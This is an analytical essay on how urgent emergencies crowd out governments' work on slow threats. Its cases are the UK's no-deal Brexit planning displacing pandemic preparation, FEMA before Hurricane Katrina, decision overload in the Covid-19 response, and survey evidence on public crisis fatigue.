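Ministers could stop setting rents because landlords and tenants would agree on them instead, and a bad agreement would mostly hurt one of the two. But if the government gave up responsibility for engineered pathogens, the danger would remain. Most of the people a pathogen killed would have had no dealings with the laboratory that made it, and no company could pay for the damage, so neither prices nor the threat of lawsuits would give the laboratory enough reason to be careful.

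Independent agencies are more promising. The Bank of England's committee has one main instrument, a target that ministers set, and regular figures on inflation. An agency that licensed DNA synthesis or tested advanced AI models could take many routine decisions away from ministers in the same way. But it would have no equivalent of the inflation figures, since several years without a catastrophe might mean only that the country had been lucky. It could refuse a licence, but it would also have to leave the hardest decisions to ministers, such as how to negotiate a treaty or whether to use force.

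McCormack and Jones (2020), in *COVID-19 and the Failed Post-Political State*, argue that Britain's regulatory way of governing caused its weak response to the pandemic. They reject explanations based on austerity or the party in power, and stress that a pandemic was neither unprecedented nor unexpected. Their essay appeared in April 2020, too early to separate these causes, but it identifies a real risk. A government that has spent decades handing work to others may lack the staff and knowledge to do that work itself when it has to.

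Governments can also shed ordinary business to make time for the dangers they must handle themselves. For a leader close to full load, even a small cut in work shortens delays a great deal. Britain gave up work on a large scale, but it has already sold many of the things that were easiest to sell. The process also took more than two decades, from King's article in 1975 through the largest privatisations in the 1980s to the Bank of England taking over interest rates in 1997. Temporary delegation in an emergency can be much faster, but permanent changes this slow would come too late for a government facing a century of technological change in ten years.

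## Inquiries into slow threats displaced by urgent ones

In 2018 and 2019, British officials put aside much of their work on pandemics to prepare for the possibility that Britain would reach its deadline for leaving the European Union without an agreement. Operation Yellowhammer, the contingency planning for this "no-deal" exit, occupied a great many people. Britain left with an agreement on 31 January 2020, the same day that England's chief medical officer announced the country's first cases of Covid-19.

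The fullest account of urgent problems crowding out a slow threat is *Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. Baroness Hallett, a former judge, could compel ministers and officials to testify and hand over documents, and her team obtained more than 200 witness statements.

### A programme already behind schedule

In October 2016 more than 950 people, mostly from government and the health service, took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal for an influenza pandemic. The organisers concluded that Britain's plans could not cope with a severe pandemic. The following February the prime minister, Theresa May, told a ministerial subcommittee that pandemic influenza was the greatest risk the country faced. In March officials set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to act on the exercise's findings.

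The board was supposed to finish its work by early 2018. In August 2017 Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's Civil Contingencies Secretariat, warned that the health department had not committed enough resources. By April 2018 ministers had set out another year of work. The subcommittee that had ordered the programme, and to which the board reported, never met after February 2017.

Hammond gave part of the explanation when she testified to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry on 16 June 2023. Her secretariat had a small standing response team and borrowed people from its other teams in an emergency. A run of emergencies from 2016 had therefore already forced it to set work aside, including an update of its 591-page emergency preparedness guide, which dated from March 2012.

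### Who decided what to stop

At the readiness board's meeting in November 2018, Hammond reported that no-deal planning had grown a great deal and would continue. The chair reminded members that prioritising some work should not mean neglecting the rest. The board had committed to meeting every six to eight weeks, but it did not meet again for a year.

The decision to scale back pandemic work passed through several levels of government. The Cabinet told departments to prioritise no-deal preparation. By January 2019 Hammond's secretariat had paused everything else except "a small number of essential activities". In the health department, an executive committee under Sir Chris Wormald, the most senior official, agreed to do less in some areas, and two of his officials, Emma Reed and Clara Swinson, decided which pandemic work to scale back or pause. A memo of 27 March 2019, two days before Britain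 was originally due to leave the EU, described the result. Matt Hancock, the health secretary at the time, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry on 27 June 2023 that he had approved the changes, though without enthusiasm, because a disorganised exit was a real threat.

The officials stopped updating the national pandemic strategy, planning for adult social care, and comparing the health service's readiness with other countries'. They kept drafting an emergency bill and continued Wormald's meetings and written updates on pandemic influenza.

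Jim Reed of the BBC reports in *Report could highlight the impact of Brexit on pandemic* that officials slowed, paused or stopped almost 20 health workstreams. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023) reports that two expert witnesses, Bruce Mann and David Alexander, wrote that the no-deal work delayed or paused a "significant majority" of the pandemic work begun in 2017. Hallett refers more cautiously to "a number of workstreams". The workstreams ranged from trivial to large, so their number is a poor measure of how much work stopped.

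Emma Reed told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry on 26 June 2023 that she had weighed "a real and present and credible threat versus the risk of a threat" and thought no-deal planning should come first for a short time. She paused care homes' pandemic plans partly because she feared that a no-deal exit would leave the homes short of staff, medicines and money. She let the board lapse because she preferred to have its staff work on the bill, planning for excess deaths and an ethics advisory group.

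A short pause in pandemic preparations was defensible. If a severe pandemic has a 2% chance of starting in any year, delaying preparations by three months adds a 0.5% chance that it arrives before they are ready, and a year's delay adds 2%. But the exit date moved from 29 March 2019 to 12 April, then to 31 October, then to 31 January 2020, and the emergency continued as long as the uncertainty did. In November 2019 the health department still listed social care, public communications and the strategy as work it would not prioritise for the next six months. By the same arithmetic, the year the programme had already lost by April 2018 added as much risk as the year it lost to Yellowhammer.

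### What the no-deal work contributed

Several witnesses said the diversion had left Britain better prepared in some ways. Hancock testified that hospitals came within hours of running out of intensive-care medicines at the peak of the pandemic. He thinks they avoided running out only because officials planning for a no-deal Brexit had learned which suppliers held which drugs, and where.

Wormald said that about 70 health staff had moved to no-deal work and that the general capabilities they built were "extremely valuable" in the pandemic (Dunton, 2023, *DHSC perm sec admits ‘ready for flu, ready for anything’ shortcomings*). Oliver Dowden, then a Cabinet Office minister, told the inquiry that the government had recruited about 15,000 extra people and was "match fit" when Covid-19 arrived. Michael Gove, who took charge of no-deal planning in July 2019, agreed.

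All of these witnesses had made or carried out the decisions, which gave them a reason to stress the benefits. But Hancock's claim about medicines is specific enough to take seriously, and Hallett reports other evidence that no-deal planning had increased stockpiles. The benefit was partly luck, because both dangers happened to threaten the supply of drugs. New customs forms would not have helped hospitals, but spare staff and knowledge of supply chains are useful in many emergencies.

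### How much harm came from the diversion

When the hearings opened, the inquiry's lead lawyer, Hugo Keith, said no-deal planning had "crowded out and prevented some or perhaps a majority of the improvements" that government knew it needed, The Independent reported. Hallett's finding was narrower. In June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons from Exercise Cygnus were still incomplete, but she concluded that the board would have missed its deadline "whether Operation Yellowhammer intervened or not". She also blamed bureaucracy, poor institutional memory and, possibly, a lack of openness.

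The diversion could have caused deaths only if officials had been on course to finish useful work by early 2020 and that work would have helped against a coronavirus. The second condition is hard to meet. Britain's only pandemic strategy, written in 2011, dealt with influenza. It said the government did not plan to close borders or stop mass gatherings in any pandemic, and Hallett found that ministers virtually abandoned it as soon as they needed it. Hancock argued that another year's work on a strategy with the wrong central assumption would have changed very little.

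| Work | What happened to it | Likely value against Covid-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the 2011 strategy | Stopped at the end of 2018 | Small, unless officials had dropped its central assumption |
| Extra capacity in adult social care | Stopped at the end of 2018, with planning largely complete but some actions outstanding | Possibly large, because the disease was most dangerous to older people |
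| Recruiting for the ethics advisory group | Stopped at the end of 2018, when the group already existed | Small |
| Studying how East Asian countries quarantine people | On hold, with no clear date or link to Yellowhammer | Possibly large |

Social care is the area most likely to have been harmed by the no-deal work. But Hancock said that completing the outstanding actions would not have solved the sector's main problem, which was that local authorities held the legal responsibility and his department could not check their plans. He believed that only two of the local emergency-planning forums had done the required work on protecting older people in a severe pandemic.

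The failure to plan for quarantine may have been the more harmful omission. In September 2016 the health department's board heard that there would be "significant issues" if Britain had to track or quarantine thousands of people. Officials later shelved the study of East Asian methods in what they called a "workload prioritisation exercise". Hallett does not date that exercise or connect it with leaving the EU. If ordinary workload was the cause, officials set the slow threat aside without a more urgent crisis competing for their time. Wormald accepted that by 2020 nobody had debated isolating large numbers of people in a pandemic.

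Scotland offers a rough comparison. Its own pandemic board did not meet for about seven months, from November 2018 to June 2019, partly because of Yellowhammer. When the pandemic struck, 8 of the 22 Cygnus recommendations were incomplete in Scotland, compared with 14 for the UK as a whole a few months later. This fits the idea that a shorter interruption did less damage, but Mann and Alexander noted that Scotland had also worked on pandemic preparedness between 2012 and 2016, when the UK government had not, so it may simply have started ahead. Officials in Wales seem to have waited for the UK government to update the 2011 strategy before finishing their own work, so the UK government's pause delayed Wales too.

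Hancock said it was "impossible to know" whether the no-deal work did more harm or good overall. More documents would not settle the question, because they can establish who stopped which work, when, and the reasons given at the time, but not how the pandemic would have gone if Britain had been better prepared.

Because inquiries usually follow disasters, they also miss most of the cases where triage worked. According to Roger Hargreaves, a senior Cabinet Office official, at least 32 emergencies since 2009 had made government shift people away from other work. Officials may have chosen well in most of them. If Britain had left the EU without a deal and run short of insulin, an inquiry might well have asked why the health department had kept so many people on influenza.

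### FEMA before Hurricane Katrina

The United States made a similar trade over a longer period. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which deals with natural disasters, was independent until March 2003, when it joined the Department of Homeland Security. Congress had created the department after the attacks of 11 September 2001, mainly to prevent terrorism.

In July 2005 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported that almost three-quarters of that year's Department of Homeland Security grant money for police, firefighters and other first responders went to programmes with an explicit focus on terrorism. Twelve of the 15 emergencies that the department used for planning were terrorist attacks. The following month Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans and killed more than a thousand people along the Gulf Coast.

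*A Failure of Initiative* (2006), a House committee's report on Hurricane Katrina, recounted warnings from emergency managers that FEMA's readiness had been eroding for years. Many of them blamed the loss of experienced staff and the transfer of preparedness work out of the agency. In a 2004 FEMA exercise called Hurricane Pam, officials worked through a similar storm that flooded New Orleans, but the resulting plans were still incomplete when Katrina arrived.

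As in Britain, the diversion explains only part of the failure. The Senate's inquiry, *Hurricane Katrina: A Nation Still Unprepared* (2006), agreed that the reorganisation had damaged FEMA's relationships with state and local officials. But it found that the agency had never been able to handle a catastrophe of that size, even when it was independent. GAO also pointed out that first responders need many of the same skills after a bombing as after a hurricane, so some of the money spent on preparing for terrorism would have helped with both.

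### Why the urgent threat wins

The British government ranked pandemic influenza as its most serious hazard, and Emma Reed recalled that the worst case in its planning was about 800,000 deaths. The government still moved staff off pandemic work when another department needed them.

No-deal planning had a deadline and ministers whose reputations depended on it, neither of which a risk register can provide. Gove said officials worked with "a ticking clock at our back", according to the BBC's live coverage by Turner, Radford and Reed. If shops had run out of food, the public would have known within days whom to blame. Nobody faced similar embarrassment over an unfinished pandemic plan in 2019, and Hancock did not recall knowing that the readiness board had stopped meeting.

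The American case suggests that an urgent threat can displace others even without a deadline. Nobody knew when terrorists would next attack, whereas the hurricane season comes every year. But terrorists had recently caused a catastrophe, and a new department had been created mainly to prevent another. Fear of blame for a repeat seems to have diverted attention from other threats, much as the exit date did in Britain.

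Where the same staff handled urgent and long-term work, this preference crowded out the long-term work. The clearest example is Hammond's secretariat, which drew its emergency staff from the teams that wrote the long-term plans. The health department is a less clear case. Emma Reed said a separate group maintained the department's general ability to respond to emergencies throughout the no-deal work, so the harm fell mainly on longer-term pandemic planning.

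Responding to the threat of a no-deal exit competed with preparing for a pandemic, even though the first emergency had passed before the second became serious. Spacing crises out would prevent this kind of harm only if the gaps were long enough for officials to catch up and they used the time to do so.

### Protecting capacity for slow threats

The last of Hallett's ten recommendations was an independent body, set up by law, to advise on preparing for emergencies that affect the whole country. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Chairs statement M1* (2024), she described it as the most important. Such a body could have warned publicly in 2019 that the pandemic programme had stalled, and ministers would then have had to defend the choice. It could not have stopped the Cabinet from moving officials, because its role would be to advise.

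Hancock saw some value in a body of this kind but warned that departments must not assume somebody else is handling the problem. Hallett, who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, had the opposite worry about the existing system, in which one department leads on each risk. In her April 2025 *Letter from the Chair to the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster*, she repeated that departments other than the Cabinet Office struggled to coordinate the rest of government.

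The government replied to the recommendations in January 2025. It agreed with them "broadly" but avoided committing to the new body, according to Markson (2025), in *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*. It chose to reform its own structures instead. In its March 2026 response to the inquiry's second report, the UK Government (2026) pointed to changes in how it manages crises and to the Resilience Action Plan it published in July 2025. Reforms inside government may well improve coordination, but the people who want staff for an urgent problem would still control the staff working on slow ones.

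None of Hallett's ten recommendations reserves staff for slow threats. One witness suggested something similar for long emergencies. He told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry on 22 June 2023 that the crisis system suited emergencies lasting two weeks or a month, and that Brexit, Covid-19, Afghanistan and Ukraine had "pulled [it] out of shape". He wanted a capability that could sustain a long response. If long emergencies had their own staff, they would take fewer people from other work, including work on slow threats.

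Ring-fencing, or reserving staff for one purpose, can keep work on a slow threat going during an emergency, but it leaves fewer people to respond. Suppose ten people in a unit of 40 normally work on a slow threat, and their project needs 20 person-years, so it should take two years. If an emergency takes everyone for the whole of the second year, the project finishes a year late. If six of the ten are ring-fenced, it finishes less than five months late, but the emergency gets 34 people instead of 40. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the six would have contributed to the emergency and whether the project is worth finishing. More protected time for the 2011 influenza strategy, for example, might have achieved little.

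The United States has put a version of this protection into law. In the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act of 2006, Congress kept FEMA inside the Department of Homeland Security but gave it back most of its preparedness work. The act also forbids the department to divert FEMA's assets, functions or missions to the continuing use of the department's other branches. It allows temporary assignments that do not reduce FEMA's ability to do its job. In August 2025, during the hurricane season, the department temporarily assigned some FEMA employees to help its immigration enforcement agency hire staff. Those assignments may have done no harm, but the department both wanted the extra help and judged whether FEMA could spare it.

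## Government capacity under the overlapping shocks of 2020 to 2023

Covid-19 was the first of several large shocks that reached governments within four years, most of them before the previous one had ended:

- Early 2020: Covid-19 spreads around the world, and governments close schools and businesses.
- 2021: demand recovers faster than factories and ports do, and computer chips and shipping containers run short.
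- 2021 to 2022: inflation climbs, to 9.1% in the United States in June 2022 and 11.1% in Britain that October.
- February 2022: Russia invades Ukraine.
- Summer 2022: Russia cuts gas deliveries to Europe, where prices reach a record in August.
- 2022 to 2023: floods displace millions of people in Pakistan, and Canada has its worst wildfire season on record.

Some of these shocks worsened others. Shortages raised prices, and the war raised the price of gas and grain further, so a bad result in 2022 could have come from these links between crises as easily as from an overloaded government.

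It could also reflect ordinary error, since governments make bad decisions in quiet years too. Good evidence of overload would show that people knew about a problem but put it off because they were busy with other work. Long hours followed by mistakes are much weaker evidence.

### What competed with Covid-19 in early 2020

The UK is the best-documented case. In *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the second report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, Hallett (2025) examined how ministers in London, Edinburgh, Cardiff and Belfast made decisions.

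Lee Cain, Boris Johnson's director of communications, wrote that Covid-19 was a "low priority" for the government in January 2020. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's hearing transcript, *Tuesday, 31 October 2023* (2023), records a lawyer listing the matters Cain had described as more prominent, including Brexit, 5G phone networks, a Cabinet reshuffle and the HS2 railway.

Johnson gave evidence both for and against overload. Covid-19 was not on the official agenda when the Cabinet met on 25 February, and in the *Written Statement of Boris Johnson* (2023) he called this "a measure of the focus we then had on other things". Eight paragraphs later he denied that he was "somehow distracted by other things" and blamed complacency. The World Health Organization had declared several international emergencies since 2009, over swine flu, polio, Ebola and Zika, and because none had affected Britain much, he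 had assumed Covid-19 would not either.

A former prime minister defending his record might prefer to blame overwork, which makes his admission of complacency somewhat more credible. But he also had a reason to reject the word "distracted", because it suggests negligence.

Johnson's account of the meetings also suggests misjudgement. The Cabinet discussed the virus on 31 January, when his briefing put the chance of the planners' worst case at about 10%. He had a separate meeting about it on 10 February, and four days later he warned the Cabinet to be ready for things to get worse. He and his colleagues discussed the problem several times but underestimated it each time. Few people outside government pressed them to think again, and Johnson points out that nobody asked him about Covid-19 at Prime Minister's Questions on 29 January or 5 February.

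Hallett's executive summary, reprinted in the local blog East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), attributes Johnson's slowness to optimism, scepticism after earlier outbreaks and, "inevitably", his attention to other priorities. Misleading assurances from officials about Britain's readiness made the slowness worse. Of these causes, only the competing priorities concern bandwidth, and the summary does not estimate how much of the delay they caused.

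The school holiday in mid-February counts against the view that load was the main cause of the delay. Hallett was surprised that neither the Cabinet nor COBR, the government's crisis committee, met during it. Johnson's statement lists a COBR meeting on 18 February, chaired by the health secretary, Matt Hancock, so the gap in meetings may have been shorter than her summary suggests. But ministers who were putting off dealing with a known danger for lack of time should have used a quiet week to catch up.

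### Four governments, one mistake

The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland were not negotiating with the EU or deciding whether to build HS2, yet they reacted no sooner than the UK government. This suggests that a crowded agenda in London did not cause the delay. The Welsh Cabinet did not consider the virus before 25 February, and ministers were still discussing it under "any other business" in Northern Ireland on 24 February and in Scotland on 25 February.

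This is only moderate evidence against overload because the four cases were not independent. Hallett found that the three smaller governments relied too much on London to lead, so one overloaded government could in principle have delayed all four. Northern Ireland had the added difficulty that its power-sharing government had returned on 11 January after a three-year gap.

### Signs of real overload

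The evidence of overload is much stronger from March. Officials had begun to doubt that COBR could "bear the weight of the whole-of-government effort". On 16 March the head of the civil service, Sir Mark Sedwill, proposed to "hugely increase the capacity" of the Cabinet Office, as his colleague Simon Ridley recalled in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 07 November 2023* (2023). The same day the government set up four ministerial groups, for health, public services, the economy and international issues, each with authority to decide matters in its own area.

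The groups were supposed to reduce the prime minister's workload. Johnson told the inquiry that many decisions proved so difficult and sensitive that "in the end they had to come to me". In the queueing model, a leader who delegates even a small share of the work can escape a long backlog. But many decisions came back to Johnson because a decision about hospitals usually also affected schools and the economy, and because ministers did not want to settle the most sensitive questions without him.

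Hallett describes another flaw, which helped to hide the overload. Munira Mirza, who ran the prime minister's policy unit, worried in March that the health department was overwhelmed. But Hancock chaired the group that should have checked on it, so she had little chance there to examine the department's capacity to supply ventilators and protective equipment.

Senior people also spent time undoing bad ideas. Helen MacNamara, the deputy cabinet secretary, had to stop a plan to experiment by reopening schools under different conditions without telling people why. Meanwhile, illness left fewer people to do the work. Johnson fell seriously ill in April, and several other ministers and advisers had Covid-19 that spring. Dominic Raab, who deputised for him, called the contingency plans for this "pretty sparse". The government's responsibilities grew while its capacity fell, the combination Anthony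 King had feared in 1975.

Even within the pandemic, some threats developed slowly. From 26 March, the prime minister's daily meetings took all their figures from a single dashboard. Working from the same numbers helped, but Hallett found that ministers sometimes overlooked harms not yet included in the dashboard, such as domestic abuse and the effects on children of missing school.

This evidence shows that a government can face more decisions than its leaders can handle well. It is weaker support for the claim about simultaneous crises, because nearly all of those decisions came from one crisis. Downing Street would have been overloaded in April 2020 even if nothing else had happened that year.

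### The estimate of 23,000 deaths

The lockdown began on 23 March, and Hallett concluded that it should have begun a week earlier. Her executive summary stated that modelling "has established" that the earlier start would have cut deaths in England's first wave, up to 1 July 2020, by 48%, or about 23,000. The 48% figure came from evidence by Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, and a paper by Knock and colleagues. The inquiry then compared the model's figure with the actual number of deaths.

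One week could matter that much because, by 23 March, government scientists thought cases were doubling every three to four days, a rate that multiplies them by 3.4 to 5 in a week.

In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation objected, in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, that the inquiry's word "established" made an uncertain estimate sound like a fact. More seriously, it objected that the inquiry's summary implied the 23,000 figure was an estimate for bringing forward the lockdown alone. Ferguson confirmed that his model had brought forward by a week both the lockdown and the voluntary measures that ministers announced on 16 March. The 23,000 is therefore an estimate for voluntary measures on 9 March followed by a lockdown on 16 March. The effect of an earlier lockdown alone would presumably be smaller.

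The regulator did not dispute Hallett's conclusion about timing. In his reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the inquiry's secretary accepted that the wording was too definitive but said the finding rested on all the evidence, not on one model. He also noted that the paper by Knock and colleagues did not make clear how it treated the voluntary measures.

Whatever the right number is, it measures the harm from delay, not from overload, because a cabinet with nothing else to deal with might also have waited. Ministers were following scientific advice to hold off on restrictions until nearer the peak. That advice rested partly on a worry that the public would tire of restrictions, which Hallett found had no basis in behavioural science. Britain was also doing so few tests that scientists didn't realise until around 13 March that there were several times as many cases as they had thought.

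### The second wave and the Delta variant

By the autumn of 2020 ministers had new committees, better data and half a year's experience, but they again acted late. Hallett thinks a short "circuit breaker" lockdown in late September or early October might have shortened or prevented England's second lockdown, which began on 5 November. The Welsh Government received advice on 5 October that it needed tighter restrictions, but did not begin a two-week lockdown until 23 October.

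Johnson's government was also negotiating a trade agreement with the EU, which it signed on 30 December, so overload might have contributed in London. But overload can hardly explain why several governments repeated the same mistake, and Hallett called the repetition inexcusable.

Wales gives reason to doubt that better organisation would have solved the problem. Hallett praises the Welsh Cabinet for taking the fullest part in decisions. In London and Edinburgh, small groups often decided first and then asked the Cabinet to approve the result. Yet Dunton (2025), in *Covid Inquiry*, reports that Wales had the highest age-adjusted death rate of the four nations between August and December 2020. Hallett thought this was probably because local restrictions had failed and ministers had relaxed the rules too quickly. Scotland, with its narrower circle of decision-makers, brought in strict local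 measures quickly and avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn.

The four governments did better in 2021. When the Delta variant appeared in March, they put off relaxing the rules so that more people could get vaccinated first. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* credits them with having learned from the earlier lockdowns. This looks like the result of practice, but they also had a vaccine by then, so a delay of a few weeks had an obvious purpose. They were also lucky. The summary says the results would have been disastrous in the second half of 2021 if the vaccines had been less effective, or if the Omicron variant had been as severe as earlier ones.

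Practice at one kind of emergency sometimes carried over to another. In May 2020 the British government replaced its four groups with two committees, one for strategy and one for operations. Officials copied the model from the committees that had managed Brexit, and Hallett judged that it worked better than the four groups had.

In Northern Ireland, preparation for a no-deal exit helped much less. More than 800 civil servants had trained for that emergency, but when the government decided on 16 March 2020 to open its crisis hub, hardly anyone volunteered to staff it. Hallett's report gives one volunteer by the next day in one passage and two out of 85 trained staff in another. The head of the civil service had no power to make trained staff move to the hub, which took ten days to open.

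### FEMA's staffing gap

Few governments publish anything close to a measure of their own workload. FEMA, the American disaster agency, comes closest. It sets targets for its disaster workforce, and GAO, Congress's auditor, checks them.

In spring 2020, for the first time, every American state was under a major disaster declaration at once. FEMA then had to manage the pandemic alongside the usual hurricanes and wildfires. In 2021 it also helped run vaccination centres and shelter children who had crossed the Mexican border alone.

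GAO reported in May 2023 that FEMA had about 11,400 disaster staff at the start of the 2022 financial year, 35% below its target of 17,670. If the target was right, each employee had about one and a half times the planned work. FEMA officials told GAO that the pandemic and the growing number of disasters had increased burnout and led more people to leave. Overload plausibly reduced FEMA's capacity to deal with the next emergency, since the staff who remained had more to do and more reason to leave.

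GAO had already found serious staffing shortages at FEMA during the disasters of 2017 and 2018, so the pandemic did not create the problem. An agency also has some reason to set its staffing targets high, and a gap doesn't show that help arrived late or that anyone decided badly. Most of the staff counted inspect damage, process claims or run field offices, so the figures are weak evidence of how much decision bandwidth FEMA's leaders had.

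### Patients who went without routine care

The clearest numbers on how the pandemic crowded out other work come from health services. The World Health Organization and UNICEF estimate that the share of infants who received all three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough fell from 86% in 2019 to 81% in 2021. The number of people newly diagnosed with tuberculosis fell from 7.1 million in 2019 to 5.8 million in 2020 because clinics were missing cases, not because fewer people were catching the disease. The World Health Organization estimated that tuberculosis deaths rose in 2020 for the first time in more than a decade.

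Non-urgent surgery stopped more abruptly. England's health service cancelled all such operations on 17 March 2020. Early in the pandemic, the CovidSurg Collaborative, an international network of surgeons, estimated that hospitals worldwide would cancel or postpone about 28 million operations over the 12 weeks of greatest disruption. This projection relied on surgeons' expectations, so it is much less certain than the counts of tuberculosis patients.

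Tuberculosis is almost a textbook slow threat, and the pandemic's effect on it was large. But hospitals moved staff and equipment to Covid-19 patients at the same time as lockdowns made travel difficult and many people stayed away for fear of infection. Only the shift of staff and equipment is crowding out, and none of the three shows that ministers forgot about tuberculosis. Cancelling surgery was deliberate triage and took a single decision.

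The recovery varied widely. Tuberculosis diagnoses reached 7.5 million in 2022, above the pre-pandemic level, probably in part because clinics were finding people they had missed. In England, by contrast, the hospital waiting list grew from roughly 4.6 million before the pandemic to nearly 7.8 million in September 2023. A backlog outlasts the surge that created it, as the queueing arithmetic predicts, but one that is still growing three years later needs another cause. The list had been growing for years before 2020, and nurses went on strike in December 2022, followed by junior doctors in March 2023.

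### How the European Union added capacity

Governments also did things they had thought impossible. In July 2020 the leaders of the EU's 27 member states agreed to borrow up to €750 billion together, a little over half for grants. They had never borrowed jointly on that scale, and several governments had strongly opposed sharing debt during the euro crisis a decade earlier. A separate scheme lent members up to €100 billion, mainly to support the wages of people on reduced hours.

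The European Commission negotiated vaccine contracts for all 27 EU countries, so they didn't each have to negotiate their own. Vaccination began more slowly than in Britain or the United States. Critics partly blamed the joint purchase, though production problems also contributed. By the end of August 2021, 70% of adults in the EU were fully vaccinated.

The EU had just been through a pandemic when it faced the war in Ukraine and a gas shortage. In the summer of 2022 it required members to fill their gas stores to at least 80% by November and asked them to use 15% less gas than usual between August and March. The EU beat both targets, with stores about 95% full by November and consumption down by about 18%.

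The EU's new habits of cooperation deserve only part of the credit for how Europe got through the gas crisis. Record prices would have reduced demand even without a target, and the winter was mild. European buyers also outbid poorer countries such as Pakistan for shipments of liquefied gas, so part of Europe's success made another country's crisis worse. The Commission pointed to the vaccine contracts when it proposed that members buy gas jointly, but that scheme opened only in 2023, after the most dangerous winter had passed.

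Emergency income support is the clearest example of how fast a government can sometimes expand. On 20 March 2020, Britain announced its furlough scheme, which paid most of the wages of people who could not work. Employers could claim a month later, and the scheme eventually supported 11.7 million jobs. Hallett found that the same government was struggling to run its own committees in the weeks when it set up the scheme. Furlough was probably easier because it needed one large decision and a set of rules. The tax authority could then make millions of payments through payroll records it already had, without ministers having to consider each employer. Reopening schools, by contrast, needed fresh judgements every few weeks.

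### A comparison of 177 countries

Case studies can't show whether capable governments generally did better. The COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators tested this in a 2022 *Lancet* study of 177 countries, covering January 2020 to September 2021. They estimated how many people in each country caught the virus and what share of them died, adjusting for factors that governments could not control, such as the age of the population. They then looked for national characteristics associated with better results.

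Scores on the standard indices of pandemic preparedness had no meaningful association with either infections or the death rate among people infected. Countries where more people trusted the government, and especially where more people trusted one another, had fewer infections. If the associations were causal, raising trust in government to at least Denmark's level in every country would have reduced infections worldwide by about 13% (uncertainty range 6% to 18%), and doing the same for trust between people would have reduced them by about 40% (24% to 51%).

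Trust itself may not have made the difference, because countries with high trust may also differ in housing, income equality or the honesty of their officials. Good government may also produce trust, in which case trust would partly reflect state capacity that the indices failed to capture. The indices mostly record whether a country has plans, laboratories and laws, which can be a poor guide to what ministers will do, as in Britain, which scored near the top before the pandemic.

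The study also doesn't measure the effect of overlapping crises. It ends before the invasion of Ukraine, and every country in it faced the same pandemic. To measure that effect, researchers would have to compare countries that faced only the pandemic with similar countries that also had another emergency. Such pairs are hard to find because poor countries with wars or debt crises had less capacity to begin with.

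### Weakened states and practised states

Earlier shocks left institutions weaker for later ones mainly where they had used up resources that are slow to replace. FEMA could not quickly recruit experienced staff, and hospitals could not quickly clear a backlog of operations. Public finances also recover slowly. In a statement to Parliament reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 25th March 2026* (2026), the British government said it was still paying back the debt from the pandemic, and the EU expects to repay its joint borrowing by 2058. Some of the capacity that governments added in 2020 therefore leaves them less money for later emergencies.

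Governments were better practised when a new shock was similar enough to an old one that they could reuse their response. The Delta variant brought another wave of the same disease. The energy shock was a new problem, but governments were by then used to giving households financial support, and Liz Truss announced a cap on British energy prices in September 2022, two days after becoming prime minister. About two weeks later, her government announced unfunded tax cuts that caused a crisis in the bond market. Higher debt after the pandemic may have made investors less forgiving, but new ministers chose to make the cuts, and their predecessors' experience did not stop them.

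That change of ministers is one of several reasons why the later years are a poor test. By 2022 many governments had new leaders, most rich countries had vaccinated their populations, and the shocks were different, so any of these could explain a better or worse response. The clearest overload in the British evidence came in the spring of 2020, when ministers faced one crisis that affected everything. If overlapping shocks were the main difficulty, central government's decision-making should have been at its worst in 2022, when the war, inflation and the energy shock coincided. No inquiry has examined that year in the detail that Hallett gave to 2020, so nobody can yet make the comparison properly.

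## Surveys and experiments on public crisis fatigue

Most emergency measures depend on the public as well as on ministers. People have to follow the rules, pay for the measures through taxes and keep voting for the politicians who support them. Crisis fatigue is a fall in the public's attention, compliance or trust as emergencies drag on or repeat. If it is common, the public would be less willing to help with each new AI-driven crisis, even if leaders were coping.

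Falling compliance can also add to leaders' workload. Suppose each infected person would infect two others on average, and a distancing rule prevents 60% of those infections. Each then infects 0.8 others, so the outbreak shrinks. If compliance slips and the rule prevents only 45%, each infects 1.1 others. The outbreak grows again, and ministers have to revisit a decision they thought was settled.

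People use the word "fatigue" for at least four different things.

| What changes | How researchers measure it | What leaders lose |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance falls | Surveys of behaviour; phone location data | Some of the effect of their measures |
| Worry falls | Questions about how serious a danger is | Public pressure to act, and support for spending |
| News avoidance rises | Questions about trying to avoid the news | A way to tell people about a new danger |
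| Political discontent rises | Questions about trust, protest and conspiracy theories | Votes, and belief in official advice |

These need not move together. Someone can be sick of a lockdown, furious with the government and still stay at home.

### Distancing fell while mask-wearing rose

*A worldwide assessment of changes in adherence to COVID-19 protective behaviours* (Petherick, Goldszmidt and colleagues, 2021) studied compliance from March to December 2020, before most countries had vaccines. It used 238,797 survey responses from 14 countries, in which people rated on a five-point scale how often they had taken various precautions in the past week. The study also used phone location data from 124 countries. For each country, it compared later months with the first 30 days of compulsory restrictions, adjusting for how strict the rules were at the time.

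By the sixth month, the average score for avoiding gatherings had fallen by 0.68 points and the score for avoiding going out by 0.54. Both had recovered slightly by the eighth month. The phone data showed the same pattern, which is reassuring because people may exaggerate their good behaviour. But mask-wearing rose throughout and was 0.99 points above its starting level by the eighth month.

If people had simply grown tired of precautions, mask-wearing should have declined along with distancing. Petherick and colleagues suggest that keeping away from other people gets harder the longer it lasts, whereas people get used to masks. Masks were also scarce at first, and official advice about them became clearer, so the rise in mask-wearing doesn't only reflect people's willingness to wear them.

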